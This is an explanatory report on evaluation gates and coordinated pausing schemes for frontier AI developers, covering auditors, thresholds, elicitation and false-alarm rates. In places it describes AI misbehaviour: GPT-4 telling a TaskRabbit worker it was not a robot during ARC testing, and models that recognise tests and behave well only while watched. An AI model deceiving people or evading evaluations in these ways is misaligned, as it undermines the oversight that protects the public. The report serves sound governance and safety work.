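# Evaluation gates and coordinated pausing in frontier AI development

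## What an evaluation gate is and why developers might pause together

An evaluation gate is a rule under which an AI developer may train, use or release a model only if the model's test results meet a stated condition. The tests look for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone build a biological weapon. If a model has such an ability, the developer stops and puts safeguards in place before going on. Coordinated pausing extends this rule across companies, so that when one developer's model fails, its rivals also stop work on similar models. Alaga and Schuett proposed this in *Coordinated pausing* in September 2023, when both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.

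### Frontier models and dangerous capabilities

Proposals of this kind cover only frontier models, which are a small share of all AI models. Alaga and Schuett take their definition from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. It defines a frontier model as one that comes close to or exceeds the average capabilities of the most capable existing models, and that differs from other models in scale, design or the resulting mix of abilities. The first condition matters because a more capable model can do more kinds of harm, and the second because researchers understand a novel model less well. The definition is relative, so a model stops being a frontier model as others overtake it. It is also imprecise, because working out "average capabilities" means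 deciding which tests to count and how to weigh them.

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model *can* do something that could cause severe harm. Shevlane and colleagues list nine abilities worth testing for. Some are plainly offensive (cyberattack, manipulation, acquiring weapons). Others would matter mainly if a model were working against its overseers, such as recognising when it is being tested, or copying itself to outside computers and paying for its own upkeep. They are concerned with harms on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

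An alignment evaluation, by contrast, tests whether a model *tends* to use its abilities harmfully. This is harder to establish because a developer needs assurance across a huge range of situations. A chatbot's statement that it does not mind being shut down is poor evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent a shutdown.

Capability tests are practical for a gate because developers can use them without first settling what goals a model has or who will get hold of it. Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned. The drawback is that a gate built this way will sometimes stop a model that would never have hurt anyone.

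### Where a gate can stand

Developers make a large language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous dataset. Fine-tuning then adjusts it on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning has it attempt answers or tasks and strengthens the behavior that scores well. Staff usually start using the model inside the company before release. Developers then release it through a product, through an interface for other programmers (an API), or by publishing its weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download.

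A gate can stand at any of these points, though what it can catch varies a good deal.

**Before pre-training**, there is no model to test, but the developer can test weaker models from earlier training runs or small experiments and forecast what the larger run will produce. Some abilities appear only at greater scale, so the forecast can miss those the gate is meant to detect.

**During training**, the developer can run tests at regular intervals. Shevlane and colleagues argue that sufficiently worrying results should delay a scheduled run or pause one already under way. The developer could then study why the ability emerged, change the data or the training method, or settle for a smaller model. They also advise developers to have other useful work ready for the idle computers and to avoid firm promises to customers and investors about release dates. Avoiding such promises seems important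 to whether a gate holds, since a company that has already sold the product has a strong reason to find that the model passed.

Tests run after fine-tuning apply to something close to what users will get. Shevlane and colleagues still want testing throughout development, because results from the end of a long process may reveal little about the underlying model, particularly if the developer has fine-tuned it for safety. Such a model may still be able to carry out requests it has learned to refuse.

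**Before internal use**, a gate is easy to leave out because the model has not left the company. But Shevlane and colleagues suggest that highly capable models could need testing even at this stage. The company's own engineers may be relying on the model to write code, and they give the example of a model able to slip subtle vulnerabilities into that code.

The stakes are much higher at the gate **before release**, because release gives far more people access to the model. Besides approving or blocking release, the developer can restrict who uses the model and for what, or start with a small group and widen access as evidence builds up. But as Alaga and Schuett point out, a developer cannot restrict access to a model it has already open-sourced. For such models, the gate before release is the last one that works.

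Developers keep changing their models after release, by fine-tuning them further or connecting them to new tools, and risky updates require new tests. Even an unchanged model can become more capable, so it could genuinely pass its tests and then fail the same ones a year later. GPT-3, for example, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance.

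In all of these cases, someone has to decide whether the model passed. Shevlane and colleagues expected developers to do much of the testing themselves, because they know their models best and have the deepest access. They thought that in a mature system of oversight, going ahead with a risky training run could require approval from an outside auditor or a regulator.

### The situation in 2023

Some of this testing had already begun. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI gave early versions to ARC Evals, the evaluations team of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, to test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC placed GPT-4 in a simple program loop that let it run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself, then gave it tasks. In one task, the model messaged a worker on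 TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. It told the worker that it was not a robot.

ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at autonomous replication. This was only partly reassuring, because ARC could not fine-tune the model and did not test the final version that OpenAI released. The same report described both steps as necessary for judging the launched model reliably. ARC Evals also tested Anthropic's Claude and Claude 2 and, according to Alaga and Schuett, again concluded that the versions it saw lacked such dangerous capabilities. Alaga and Schuett found that it remained unclear what a developer should do if one of these tests came back positive, and a test needs an answer to that question before it can serve as a gate.

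The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, was the best-known call for a pause that year. It called on all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and it did not involve tests. As The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) quoted it, the pause was to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", with a government moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. Fortune (2023) noted that the letter did not explain how verification would work.

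The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, explained its call for a pause in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). The pause would not affect existing products or most AI research. The institute proposed using the amount of computation used in training as a proxy for whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4". As a precedent, it cited genetics, where scientists had halted experiments with recombinant DNA over safety concerns and then agreed on rules at the 1975 Asilomar conference.

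More than 30,000 people, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause, but no pause followed. Six months later Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder and the letter's organiser, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the companies to stop, and blamed a "race to the bottom" between them. By then the institute was asking for regulation (*As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI*, Future of Life Institute, 2023).

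Specialists were much more united on a pause that depended on test results. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts to rate 50 statements about what leading developers should do. Fifty-one replied between 26 April and 8 May, about half of them from those developers. Among the respondents, 98% somewhat or strongly agreed that developers should test for dangerous capabilities, and 92% (47 of 51) agreed that developers should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". Alaga and Schuett give the second figure as 93%.

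These numbers call for some caution. The survey team chose the invitees and conceded that the list probably leaned towards people they knew. They also suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement. "Sufficiently dangerous" is very abstract, so two people can both endorse the statement and still disagree about which models qualify. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents from the developers gave the pause an average of 1.4, against 1.9 for everyone else. The gap was not statistically significant in so small a sample, but it is in the expected direction, since the developers' staff would have to do the pausing.

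The survey also never asked whether a developer should pause because of a rival's failed test. The closest items were about sharing information with rivals. Only 42% of the 38 people who answered thought developers should notify each other before deploying powerful models, the lowest support for any of the 50 statements. Yet 96% of the full sample agreed that developers should report accidents and near misses to state bodies and to other developers. So the experts' reluctance to support notification does not seem to extend to reports of accidents and near misses. It is unknown whether they would have accepted a duty to pause after hearing such reports. Schuett and colleagues called for more work on whether coordinated pausing was feasible, a question Schuett then took up with Alaga.

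### Moratorium, individual gate and coordinated pause

By late 2023, then, there were three different proposals in circulation that people could loosely call "a pause".

| Proposal | What starts it | Who stops | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional moratorium | A decision to stop, whatever tests show | Every developer training models above a set level | A date, or a further decision |
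| Individual gate | A failed evaluation | The developer whose model failed | That developer meets its condition for restarting |
| Coordinated pause | A failed evaluation at any one developer | That developer and others with similar models | The paused developers reach a safety threshold |

The open letter called for a moratorium. Developers' own safety policies mostly contain individual gates. The coordinated pause is Alaga and Schuett's scheme, which has five steps, from testing to restart. They name its trigger as one of the main differences from a general moratorium.

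The trigger matters partly because of who can agree to it. To support the letter, a person more or less had to believe that the next generation of models was dangerous enough to justify stopping now. A gate asks for less. Someone who expects every model to pass for the next decade can still sign up, because on their view the rule will cost nothing beyond the testing. (Much of the disagreement then moves into the question of what counts as failing, where it may prove just as stubborn.)

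A moratorium's one real advantage over both kinds of gate is that it does not depend on good tests. Shevlane and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations will miss some risks. Testers cannot check for a route to disaster that nobody has thought of, and a model that recognises a test might behave well only while the test lasts. A moratorium would stop such a model even though it could pass through a gate. But a moratorium also stops everything harmless, for a period unrelated to how long any particular problem takes to fix.

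### What a developer cannot achieve by stopping alone

If a gate already stops the dangerous model, it is not obvious why other developers should have to pause too. Alaga and Schuett base their case on two distinct problems that require somewhat different responses.

One reason to pause together is competition. A developer that pauses alone loses time, revenue and perhaps its market position while its rivals carry on. If it expects this, it may avoid pausing, or avoid looking very hard for reasons to pause. Alaga and Schuett cite Google's announcement, after OpenAI released ChatGPT, that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take. Participants in a workshop that Schuett and colleagues held alongside the survey also said that developers might give up profit for safety only if the others did so too, and that each could tell itself that a less responsible company would otherwise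 get there first. The Future of Life Institute argued similarly for its letter, claiming that developers would like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to keep going. On this view, a shared commitment mainly helps by letting a developer that has to stop lose less by stopping.

The other problem would remain even if every developer were willing to accept the disadvantages of pausing. Frontier developers build broadly similar systems, so a dangerous ability in one model suggests that others may have it too. Alaga and Schuett think most developers would decline to release a model that had failed its tests, but they find it plausible that other developers would keep deploying similar models with the same ability, which would leave the public no safer.

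Passing on the warning would help with this, and Shevlane and colleagues had already recommended that developers report worrying results to each other so that others could avoid training risky systems. But they also saw a risk. Dangerous abilities tend to go along with general ability, so a warning also tells rivals how far ahead the sender is, and those who are behind may cut back on safety to catch up. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggested sharing less, for instance by reporting only when a model passes some high threshold. Alaga and Schuett go further and would require developers who receive the warning to stop work on similar models. A rival would have to stop as soon as it learned it was behind, which ought to remove much of the temptation to race.

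It is hard to say whether the scheme would work that way. Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that it had no empirical evidence behind it and that its supposed benefits rest mainly on "abstract plausibility considerations". Much also depends on how "similar" is defined. They mention architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible measures and leave the definition to later research. A broad definition would halt companies whose own models had passed every test, and they could reasonably object, while a narrow one could leave the failing developer pausing alone, as it would without the scheme. The choice also depends on how close the competitors are. One failure is probably evidence about every developer's current models when several are level. If one developer is far ahead, its rivals may have nothing similar to pause yet, and its failure is mostly relevant to the models they plan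 to train next.

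## Alaga and Schuett's scheme: five steps and four versions

Alaga and Schuett's scheme has five steps: a test for dangerous abilities, a pause by the developer whose model fails it, a pause by rival developers, an investigation and a restart. Public pressure, a contract, a shared auditor or a law could enforce the same steps. In practice the steps would overlap. For example, the investigation should begin as soon as someone finds a dangerous ability, even if the warnings to rivals are still going out.

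### The five steps

The first step is to test frontier models, ideally all of them, for dangerous capabilities. Each model passes or fails. Alaga and Schuett would let a developer write and run its own tests, have an outside organisation such as ARC Evals do both, or run tests that outsiders have written. Developers could also examine each other's models, but this was one of the least popular ideas in Schuett's expert survey, averaging 0.7 on the scale from −2 to 2. Developers' staff rated it higher (1.2) than academics did (0.3), although the difference was not statistically significant.

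Testing takes time that a developer would rather spend launching a product, so Alaga and Schuett expect some developers to skip it. By default, nothing would stop them. A developer that wanted to reassure outsiders could set up a way for staff to report skipped tests to an ethics board or a regulator. It could also let an outside body read documents, interview employees and attend meetings.

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett knew of ready-to-use evaluations only for power-seeking, meaning a model's attempts to gain and keep power its developers did not intend it to have. They knew of none for weapons development, although outside experts testing GPT-4 for OpenAI had checked whether it could provide the information needed to make weapons.

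When a model fails, its developer moves to the second step, the individual pause, and stops four things:

- **Development.** The developer halts the training of the failed model, including any fine-tuning, and delays training runs it has scheduled. It does the same for similar models, which might acquire the same ability.
- **Deployment.** It does not release the failed model or similar ones.
- **Access to similar models it has already released.** It restricts who can use them and how.
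- **Publication of related research.** It holds back findings that could help others build a model with the same ability.

Alaga and Schuett argue that developers should stop training a dangerous model even if nobody is going to release it, because further training would probably make it more dangerous. They also say a model can do harm before release if the company uses it internally or if someone leaks or steals it.

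A developer cannot restrict access to a model whose weights are already public. It also cannot know in advance which of its models will resemble one that fails, so Alaga and Schuett want participants to stop open-sourcing frontier models. They do not object to open-sourcing other models. Even so, this would be a much bigger sacrifice for a company that builds its business on open models than for one that already sells access.

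Alaga and Schuett are confident that developers should hold back publication of related research but "less certain" that they should stop doing it. But they worry that developers could keep improving their algorithms during a pause, leading to a sudden jump in ability when full-scale training resumes. To prevent this, they want the restrictions to slow capabilities research as well as deployment. That seems hard to achieve if related research continues in private.

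In the third step, the coordinated pause, other developers learn of the failure and stop the same four activities for their own similar models, whether or not those models have failed an evaluation. The first developer could tell them directly, announce the failure publicly, or inform a third party that passes the warning on. Alaga and Schuett see some advantage in using a third party, because it might avoid some of the antitrust problems that arise when competitors discuss stopping work.

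The fourth step is the investigation, which should explain the failure and produce adequate safeguards. The developer first isolates the model and tightens security against theft, perhaps eventually enough to keep out a hostile state. It then tries to find out why the model failed. More testing may help, and so may interpretability research, which studies a model's inner workings, though in 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought this research too slow to be practical during a pause. The developer then makes the model safer, for instance through fine-tuning, so the second step's ban on fine-tuning cannot be total. It also plans controls such as a staged release. Because some techniques that make models safer also make them more capable, Alaga and Schuett suggest limiting the data and computing power available for safety work during a pause.

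Most of the investigation falls to the developer whose model failed. If an independent auditor ran the tests, that auditor will often be best placed to explain the result, and other auditors could try to replicate it. Alaga and Schuett doubt that rivals could help, given antitrust law and the secrecy around each company's models, but they think rivals should strengthen their own safeguards where the findings apply to them. They also think a third party should probably oversee the whole investigation.

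In the fifth step, developers restart once the model reaches a safety threshold. The model might have to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed. Each developer could decide for itself when to restart, all of them could vote, or an outside body could decide. If developers decide for themselves, Alaga and Schuett expect rivals to want to restart sooner than the developer whose model failed.

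### Who is in charge in each version

Alaga and Schuett combine these options into four versions of the scheme. In all four, the same things trigger a pause and developers stop the same activities. The versions differ mainly in who holds the power.

| Version | Who tests | Who monitors | Who notifies rivals | Who permits the restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, a third party or both | No formal monitor, only public pressure and whistleblowers | No set messenger; rivals learn from published results and incidents | Each developer for itself |
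| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers | The developer whose model failed | The developers collectively |
| Mutual auditor | The shared auditor | The shared auditor | The shared auditor | The shared auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

**Voluntary pausing** is close to the situation in 2023. Developers promise nothing, but the public expects them to publish test results before they release a frontier model or publish related research. Outside researchers then have a "public commentary period" to examine the results and raise concerns. If the concerns are serious enough, public pressure may lead the developer and its rivals to pause.

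This is the easiest version to put in place, and it can adapt quickly, since one alarming incident may change public expectations faster than anyone can amend a contract or law. But each developer chooses its own tests and decides how long to stop. A developer can run its tests in a way that keeps its models below the danger threshold, perhaps without meaning to. Money, prestige or national interests may also outweigh public pressure, especially when the stakes are high. Alaga and Schuett prefer any of the other versions and see this one as a temporary measure.

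Under a **pausing agreement**, developers sign a contract with one another, agreeing to have a third party test their models, to tell each other about failures and to pause until the models reach the safety threshold. The contract sets penalties for breaking these promises, and an independent arbitrator, such as a panel of experts, settles disputes. Alaga and Schuett think this would be better than voluntary pausing because the promises are binding. But they doubt that developers would sign, and they dislike leaving a question of public safety to private companies. A pausing agreement may also be the hardest version to reconcile with antitrust law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sees considerable legal risk in such an agreement but none in pauses that the law requires.

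A variant would replace the joint contract with separate agreements between each developer and a third party. Alaga and Schuett suggest using the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. Members would have to report any failed evaluation to the Forum and, as a condition of membership, pause when it told them that another member's model had failed. The Forum would not test models itself. Alaga and Schuett recommend that the four founders give it this role straight away rather than wait for a stronger version.

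By late 2025 the Forum had some of what this variant needs. Felstead lists Amazon and Meta as members alongside the founders, and describes an information-sharing agreement between member companies that the Forum announced in March 2025. The agreement is voluntary, and he found very few public details about how it works. A channel for warnings is useful, but the variant also needs members to accept a duty to stop when they receive one.

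In the **mutual auditor** version, every participating developer makes an agreement with the same outside organisation. The auditor designs the tests, with input from the developers, and runs them on all their frontier models. Each developer agrees to pause if its own model fails or if the auditor reports that another developer's model has failed. Each also allows the auditor to tell the other developers when its model fails, and promises not to restart without the auditor's permission.

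Alaga and Schuett argue that in this version every model would face the same tests and thresholds, that an outsider would probably be less biased than the developer, and that the auditor's access to the models would help it check whether developers had stopped. But a developer would be giving one organisation the power to cost it billions of dollars in revenue. Alaga and Schuett think developers might accept this only if they trusted the auditor, the tests were objective enough and their main competitors joined too, and perhaps not even then. An irresponsible auditor could also create danger, because testing for a harmful ability involves trying to bring it out. Alaga and Schuett still conclude that this version is close to the "sweet spot" between what would be good for society and what could realistically happen.

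In a variant with several auditors, each developer picks its own. The auditors might include specialists such as Apollo Research and large accountancy firms that hire experts. A failure reported by any auditor would still start a pause for every developer with similar models. Developers would no longer have to agree on a single auditor, and different tests might find different problems. But Alaga and Schuett expect that a common danger threshold would be harder to set when auditors run different tests.

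Alaga and Schuett eventually want **legal requirements**. The law would require developers to hire an outside auditor, pause after a failed test and notify a regulator immediately. The regulator could investigate and impose fines. Alaga and Schuett expect this version to achieve the highest compliance, and it is the only one in which a democratically legitimate body takes part in the decision to pause. Its main drawbacks are that legislation is slow, developers may lobby to weaken it, and a government may want its regulator to be lenient with the industry.

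Alaga and Schuett write that the regulator in this version would alert other developers, "asking them to also suspend similar activities", but it is unclear whether those developers could refuse. If they could, the law would make the individual pause mandatory but leave the coordinated pause voluntary. Alaga and Schuett probably intend more than this, but a legislator would have to make it explicit.

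### An example with three developers

Suppose developers A, B and C all use the same mutual auditor. A is halfway through training a new model. B already sells access to a model of similar size and design, and C plans to start training one next month.

The auditor tests A's unfinished model to see whether it could help someone without specialist training make a biological weapon. The model does well enough to cross the danger threshold, so it fails the test. A stops the training run, delays similar runs and holds back a paper on its training method. If A has already released a similar model, it restricts access to that model.

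The auditor then notifies B and C. B has to restrict access to a product its customers pay for, and C has to postpone its training run. Both also hold back related research. None of their models has failed the test, and they pause only because their models are similar to A's.

During the pause, A isolates its model, and the auditor helps work out where the ability came from. Suppose they trace it to a collection of virology papers in the training data. A could retrain the model without those papers and add a filter that blocks dangerous questions once the model is on sale. B and C check whether they used the same papers and make similar changes if they did.

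Finally, the auditor gives A's revised model a harder and broader set of tests. If the model passes, A can resume training. B and C also need the auditor's permission to resume. Alaga and Schuett do not say whether B could restart early if its own model passed the biology test while A was still making repairs. The auditor could presumably allow it, since it makes the decision. Otherwise, B might lose months of revenue because of a problem its model does not have.

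Under voluntary pausing, the process could break down much earlier. A might not test for biological risks at all, or might choose a test that its model is likely to pass. Even if A found the problem, B and C might never hear about it. The public expects developers to publish results before a release or a research publication, but A's model is still in training. If A quietly abandoned the model or spent a year fixing it, there would be no release to prompt disclosure. B would keep selling its model, and C would start training on schedule.

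If A did publish the result, researchers and the public might press B and C to stop. B would have to weigh that pressure against its income from a product that had not failed any evaluation. Each company that paused would also choose when to restart, and C might well decide that a week was enough.

### What the scheme leaves undefined

The example works only because it assumes answers to questions that Alaga and Schuett leave open, such as how well a model has to do on the biology test before it counts as dangerous. They want the danger threshold to be very high because a pause is so disruptive, but also want it to catch every model that could cause severe harm. They do not propose a threshold or a way of setting one.

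The example also assumes that B's model is "similar" to A's, a term Alaga and Schuett do not define precisely. They do not precisely define "related" research either. A paper explaining how A's model learned virology would surely count, but one on how to train any large model more cheaply might not, even though it could also help someone build a model like A's.

In the mutual auditor version, the auditor could settle such questions case by case. But vaguer terms would give the auditor more discretion, which may make developers less willing to sign. Under a pausing agreement, the developers would have to write the definitions into a contract before anyone knew whose model would fail first. This might make the developers fairer to each other, but they would all have an interest in narrow definitions.

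The claimed benefits are just as untested. Alaga and Schuett think more time for safety research may be one of the main ones. During a pause, researchers could study a real model with a dangerous ability, whereas much earlier work was theoretical or used toy models. This seems reasonable, but the value of the extra time depends on whether a pause would last long enough for researchers to learn much.

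Alaga and Schuett also expect the threat of a pause to encourage safety work. A developer can avoid pauses by ensuring that its own models and its rivals' models pass their tests, so it has a reason to invest in safety and share what it learns. But it could also avoid pauses by training dangerous models to pass those particular tests. Alaga and Schuett count this among the most important obstacles and suggest keeping test questions and parts of the method secret. Nobody can say which response would be more common, because there is no experience of such pauses.

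### Objections to the auditor and to the weaker versions

The mutual auditor version works best if every developer uses the same auditor, which may be unrealistic. Auditing can be profitable, so new firms are likely to enter the market. A developer with a choice might look for an auditor that is respectable enough to satisfy outsiders but lenient enough to defer to the developer's own view of its models. Auditors could then compete for clients by lowering their standards, creating a race to the bottom among auditors as well as developers.

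The version with several auditors partly addresses this serious problem. A developer with a lenient auditor might avoid triggering a pause itself, but it would still have to stop if a stricter auditor failed a similar model at another company. This protection is weakest when the developer with the lenient auditor is far ahead of its competitors. No other auditor would then have a comparable model to test, so the most dangerous model in the industry could go unnoticed.

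Developments in 2026 suggest there will be several auditors. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company is working with METR (the non-profit called ARC Evals in 2023), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. It was also in early talks with others. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for the first phase of its own programme.

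However, METR appears on both lists. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett named it as apparently the only organisation able to serve as a mutual auditor. The argument about profit also does not fit METR very well. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it access to models and free usage. A non-profit funded this way has less reason to please a client than a firm that depends on audit fees, although it still needs developers to give it access.

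METR's work for Anthropic and OpenAI still falls short of the mutual auditor's role in Alaga and Schuett's scheme. Anthropic has started giving a METR team employee-like access, and METR will publish its risk assessments. At OpenAI, ITPro reports, METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements, which OpenAI signed on 16 November, but argues that they provide less than the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. Besides access and the right to publish, a mutual auditor would need permission to warn one company about the other's failed test and authority to keep both from restarting.

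A developer that can edit an auditor's report still keeps most of its control, even if the report is published. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, but NDTV notes that Anthropic's redactions restricted how METR could present its more detailed estimates.

Other measures could discourage developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms of engagement, disclosure of financial relationships and waiting periods for people moving between auditors and developers. It also proposes an oversight body that can withdraw auditors' accreditation, modelled on the board that supervises company auditors in the United States. Anthropic has proposed a system that would rate evaluators and assign them to developers, according to The Decoder's *Dario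 Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. If developers could not choose their auditors, auditors would gain little by being lenient. But a coordinated pause would still require the auditors to agree on what counts as a failure.

An auditor might also hesitate to order a pause for fear that the client would sue over lost profits. The mutual auditor version reduces this risk, because developers agree beforehand to stop when the auditor tells them to. But Alaga and Schuett expect some decisions to involve subjective judgement, and a company losing billions would still have good reason to argue that the auditor had judged badly. They do not discuss the auditor's liability. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practices. Any organisation would probably need such protection before taking on this role.

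Another weakness of voluntary pausing and the pausing agreement is that developers may supply models privately to individual clients. These deals can be confidential, so the public and rival developers, who do the monitoring in these two versions, may not know that a model is in use. Alaga and Schuett also describe deployed models as those "made available to the public", which might not cover a private sale. A whistleblower could still reveal such a sale. A mutual auditor would be in a better position, because it would test every frontier model a participant developed, whoever the customer was.

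It is also doubtful that penalties would hold developers to a pausing agreement. Competitors may have little commercial interest in enforcing them, and might let the agreement lapse once a dispute or an antitrust question came up. Alaga and Schuett accept that a developer could break the contract and pay the penalty. They suggest setting prohibitive penalties tied to revenue, but larger penalties would also make developers less willing to sign. Suspending or expelling a company from an industry body might be easier, which favours the Frontier Model Forum variant. But a developer facing billions in losses from a pause might accept losing its membership.

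## When a test result should stop a model

Every version of coordinated pausing starts when a model fails a test, but Alaga and Schuett left it to others to decide what counts as failing. There is now a fairly clear method for setting a danger threshold. Telling whether a model has crossed that threshold is harder, and the newest models have made it harder still.

### From a harm scenario to a threshold

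A test score is useful for a gate only after someone has connected it to a particular harm. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, explain how to do this, using cybersecurity as their example. They start with the decision that depends on the test, such as whether to release a model. They then describe who might use the model to cause harm and how, and narrow this to specific scenarios. Finally, they work out which ability would make the critical difference to an attacker in those scenarios, and how much of it would be dangerous.

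In the main example, an official has to decide whether to allow the release of an AI system that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure. The official is worried about insiders, who can already program and know the systems where they work, so help with either would change little. They lack the skill to get from one computer on the network to more important ones while running malicious code. One possible threshold is therefore the ability to do this with a high chance of escaping standard security software.

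Gekker and colleagues want thresholds that are convenient to measure and closely tied to the threat. They also think it is crucial that experts who see the same results can agree on whether the model has crossed the threshold. People should argue about the threshold while they are designing the test, since a dispute after a model has been tested does far more damage. This probably matters even more for a coordinated pause, because a rival developer that has to stop over someone else's model will look for reasons to contest the result.

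Developers rely mainly on capability thresholds, which concern what a model can do. The alternative is a risk threshold, which limits the probability and severity of harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that risk models covering every scenario are extremely difficult to develop, and notes that developers commonly use capability as a proxy for risk. However, a capability threshold does not account for how good society's other defences are.

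The test is usually a proxy too, since nobody can let a model attack a real power station. Gekker and colleagues consider a test of whether a model can find new security flaws. The model receives flawed code and has to exploit the flaw to obtain a hidden piece of text. It may instead remember the solution, if the task was in its training data, or find a description of the flaw online. Testers can cut off internet access, but this makes the test less realistic because real attackers have it.

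Whether a gate stops a model can depend on which task it uses as a proxy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives success rates for AI agents working alone on the company's own research in 2026. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. A gate meant to catch AI that can do AI research might stop a model if it tested monitoring, but pass the same model if it tested writing that code.

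### Early warnings and the burden of proof

A model that reaches the danger threshold is already dangerous, so testers can set an early-warning level some way below it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes paired thresholds, under which a developer should pause if its model reaches a certain level of risk before its safeguards reach a matching level. An early warning gives the developer time to build those safeguards and perhaps avoid the pause.

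How far below the threshold the warning should sit depends on how quickly models improve and how long passes between tests. METR measures ability with a "50% time horizon", which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the time horizon of the best models doubles about every 3.6 months.

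Suppose the danger threshold is 24 hours and an auditor tests every three months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon could grow by a factor of 2^(3/3.6), or about 1.8, between tests. The warning level would have to be about 13 hours to catch a model before it reached 24. With tests every six months, the factor would be 3.2 and the warning level between seven and eight hours.

This assumes steady progress, but an unexpected jump could carry a model past both levels at once. Most test scores also lack even a rough unit such as hours. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability works like a thermometer, on which each degree is the same amount of heat. A warning level ten points below the danger threshold might therefore leave a large margin or hardly any.

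A gate also needs a rule for uncertain results. Developers could pause only if the evidence shows that a model is over the threshold, or follow a stricter rule and pause unless testers can rule this out. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If the threshold were twice the earlier pace, Anthropic could continue under the first rule but would have to pause under the stricter one.

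Requiring developers to stop only if somebody proves danger also lets them benefit from vague tests, whereas requiring them to stop unless somebody rules danger out gives them a reason to pay for better ones. But the stricter rule could halt a whole industry because of a bad test, which is hard to reconcile with Alaga and Schuett's wish for pauses to be rare.

Loosely worded thresholds make the problem worse. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the same study and thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Stelling and colleagues found this kind of vagueness was common when they graded twelve developers' safety frameworks. Every framework scored below 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept.

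### Bringing out what a model can do

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not bring the ability out. Trying to bring it out is called elicitation, and testers can do this by improving the instructions, giving the model better tools, fine-tuning it, or using a version that does not refuse dangerous requests. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes sufficient elicitation a condition for relying on dangerous capability evaluations. If elicitation is weak, the gate will pass models it should stop.

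The number of attempts alone can greatly change the chance of success. A model that succeeds at a break-in once in 20 tries will usually fail a test that allows a single try, but a criminal using it who can try 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), if the attempts are independent and the failures do not give the criminal away.

Elicitation has no natural end point. Testers can show that a model has an ability, but a negative result only means they did not find it with the methods and time they had. A gate would therefore need to specify a minimum effort, including the number of attempts, the tools and the amount of fine-tuning, because otherwise a developer could pass by giving up early.

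How hard testers should try to draw out a model's dangerous capabilities depends on who might misuse it. Fine-tuning a model on hacking may teach it new skills, so the test would be unfair if customers could never fine-tune it that way. The test would be reasonable if the developer plans to publish the model's weights, because anyone could then do the same.

### False alarms and missed dangers

A coordinated pause makes false alarms much more expensive, because one mistaken result stops several companies. Suppose six developers each train four models a year and an auditor runs five tests on each model, making 120 tests in all. Suppose every model is safe, but each test has a 2% chance of failing a safe model. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false pause during the year is

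1 − 0.98¹²⁰ ≈ 0.91.

The scheme would produce an average of 2.4 false alarms a year. If each led to a six-week pause, the developers would lose about 14 weeks a year unnecessarily. With individual gates, only a developer's own 20 tests could pause its work, and the chance of at least one false alarm among them is 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰). Joining the scheme raises that chance to 91%.

Real tests would not be fully independent, since five tests of the same model may share a flaw. False alarms would then tend to cluster, which makes a year without a false alarm more likely, though the average number stays the same.

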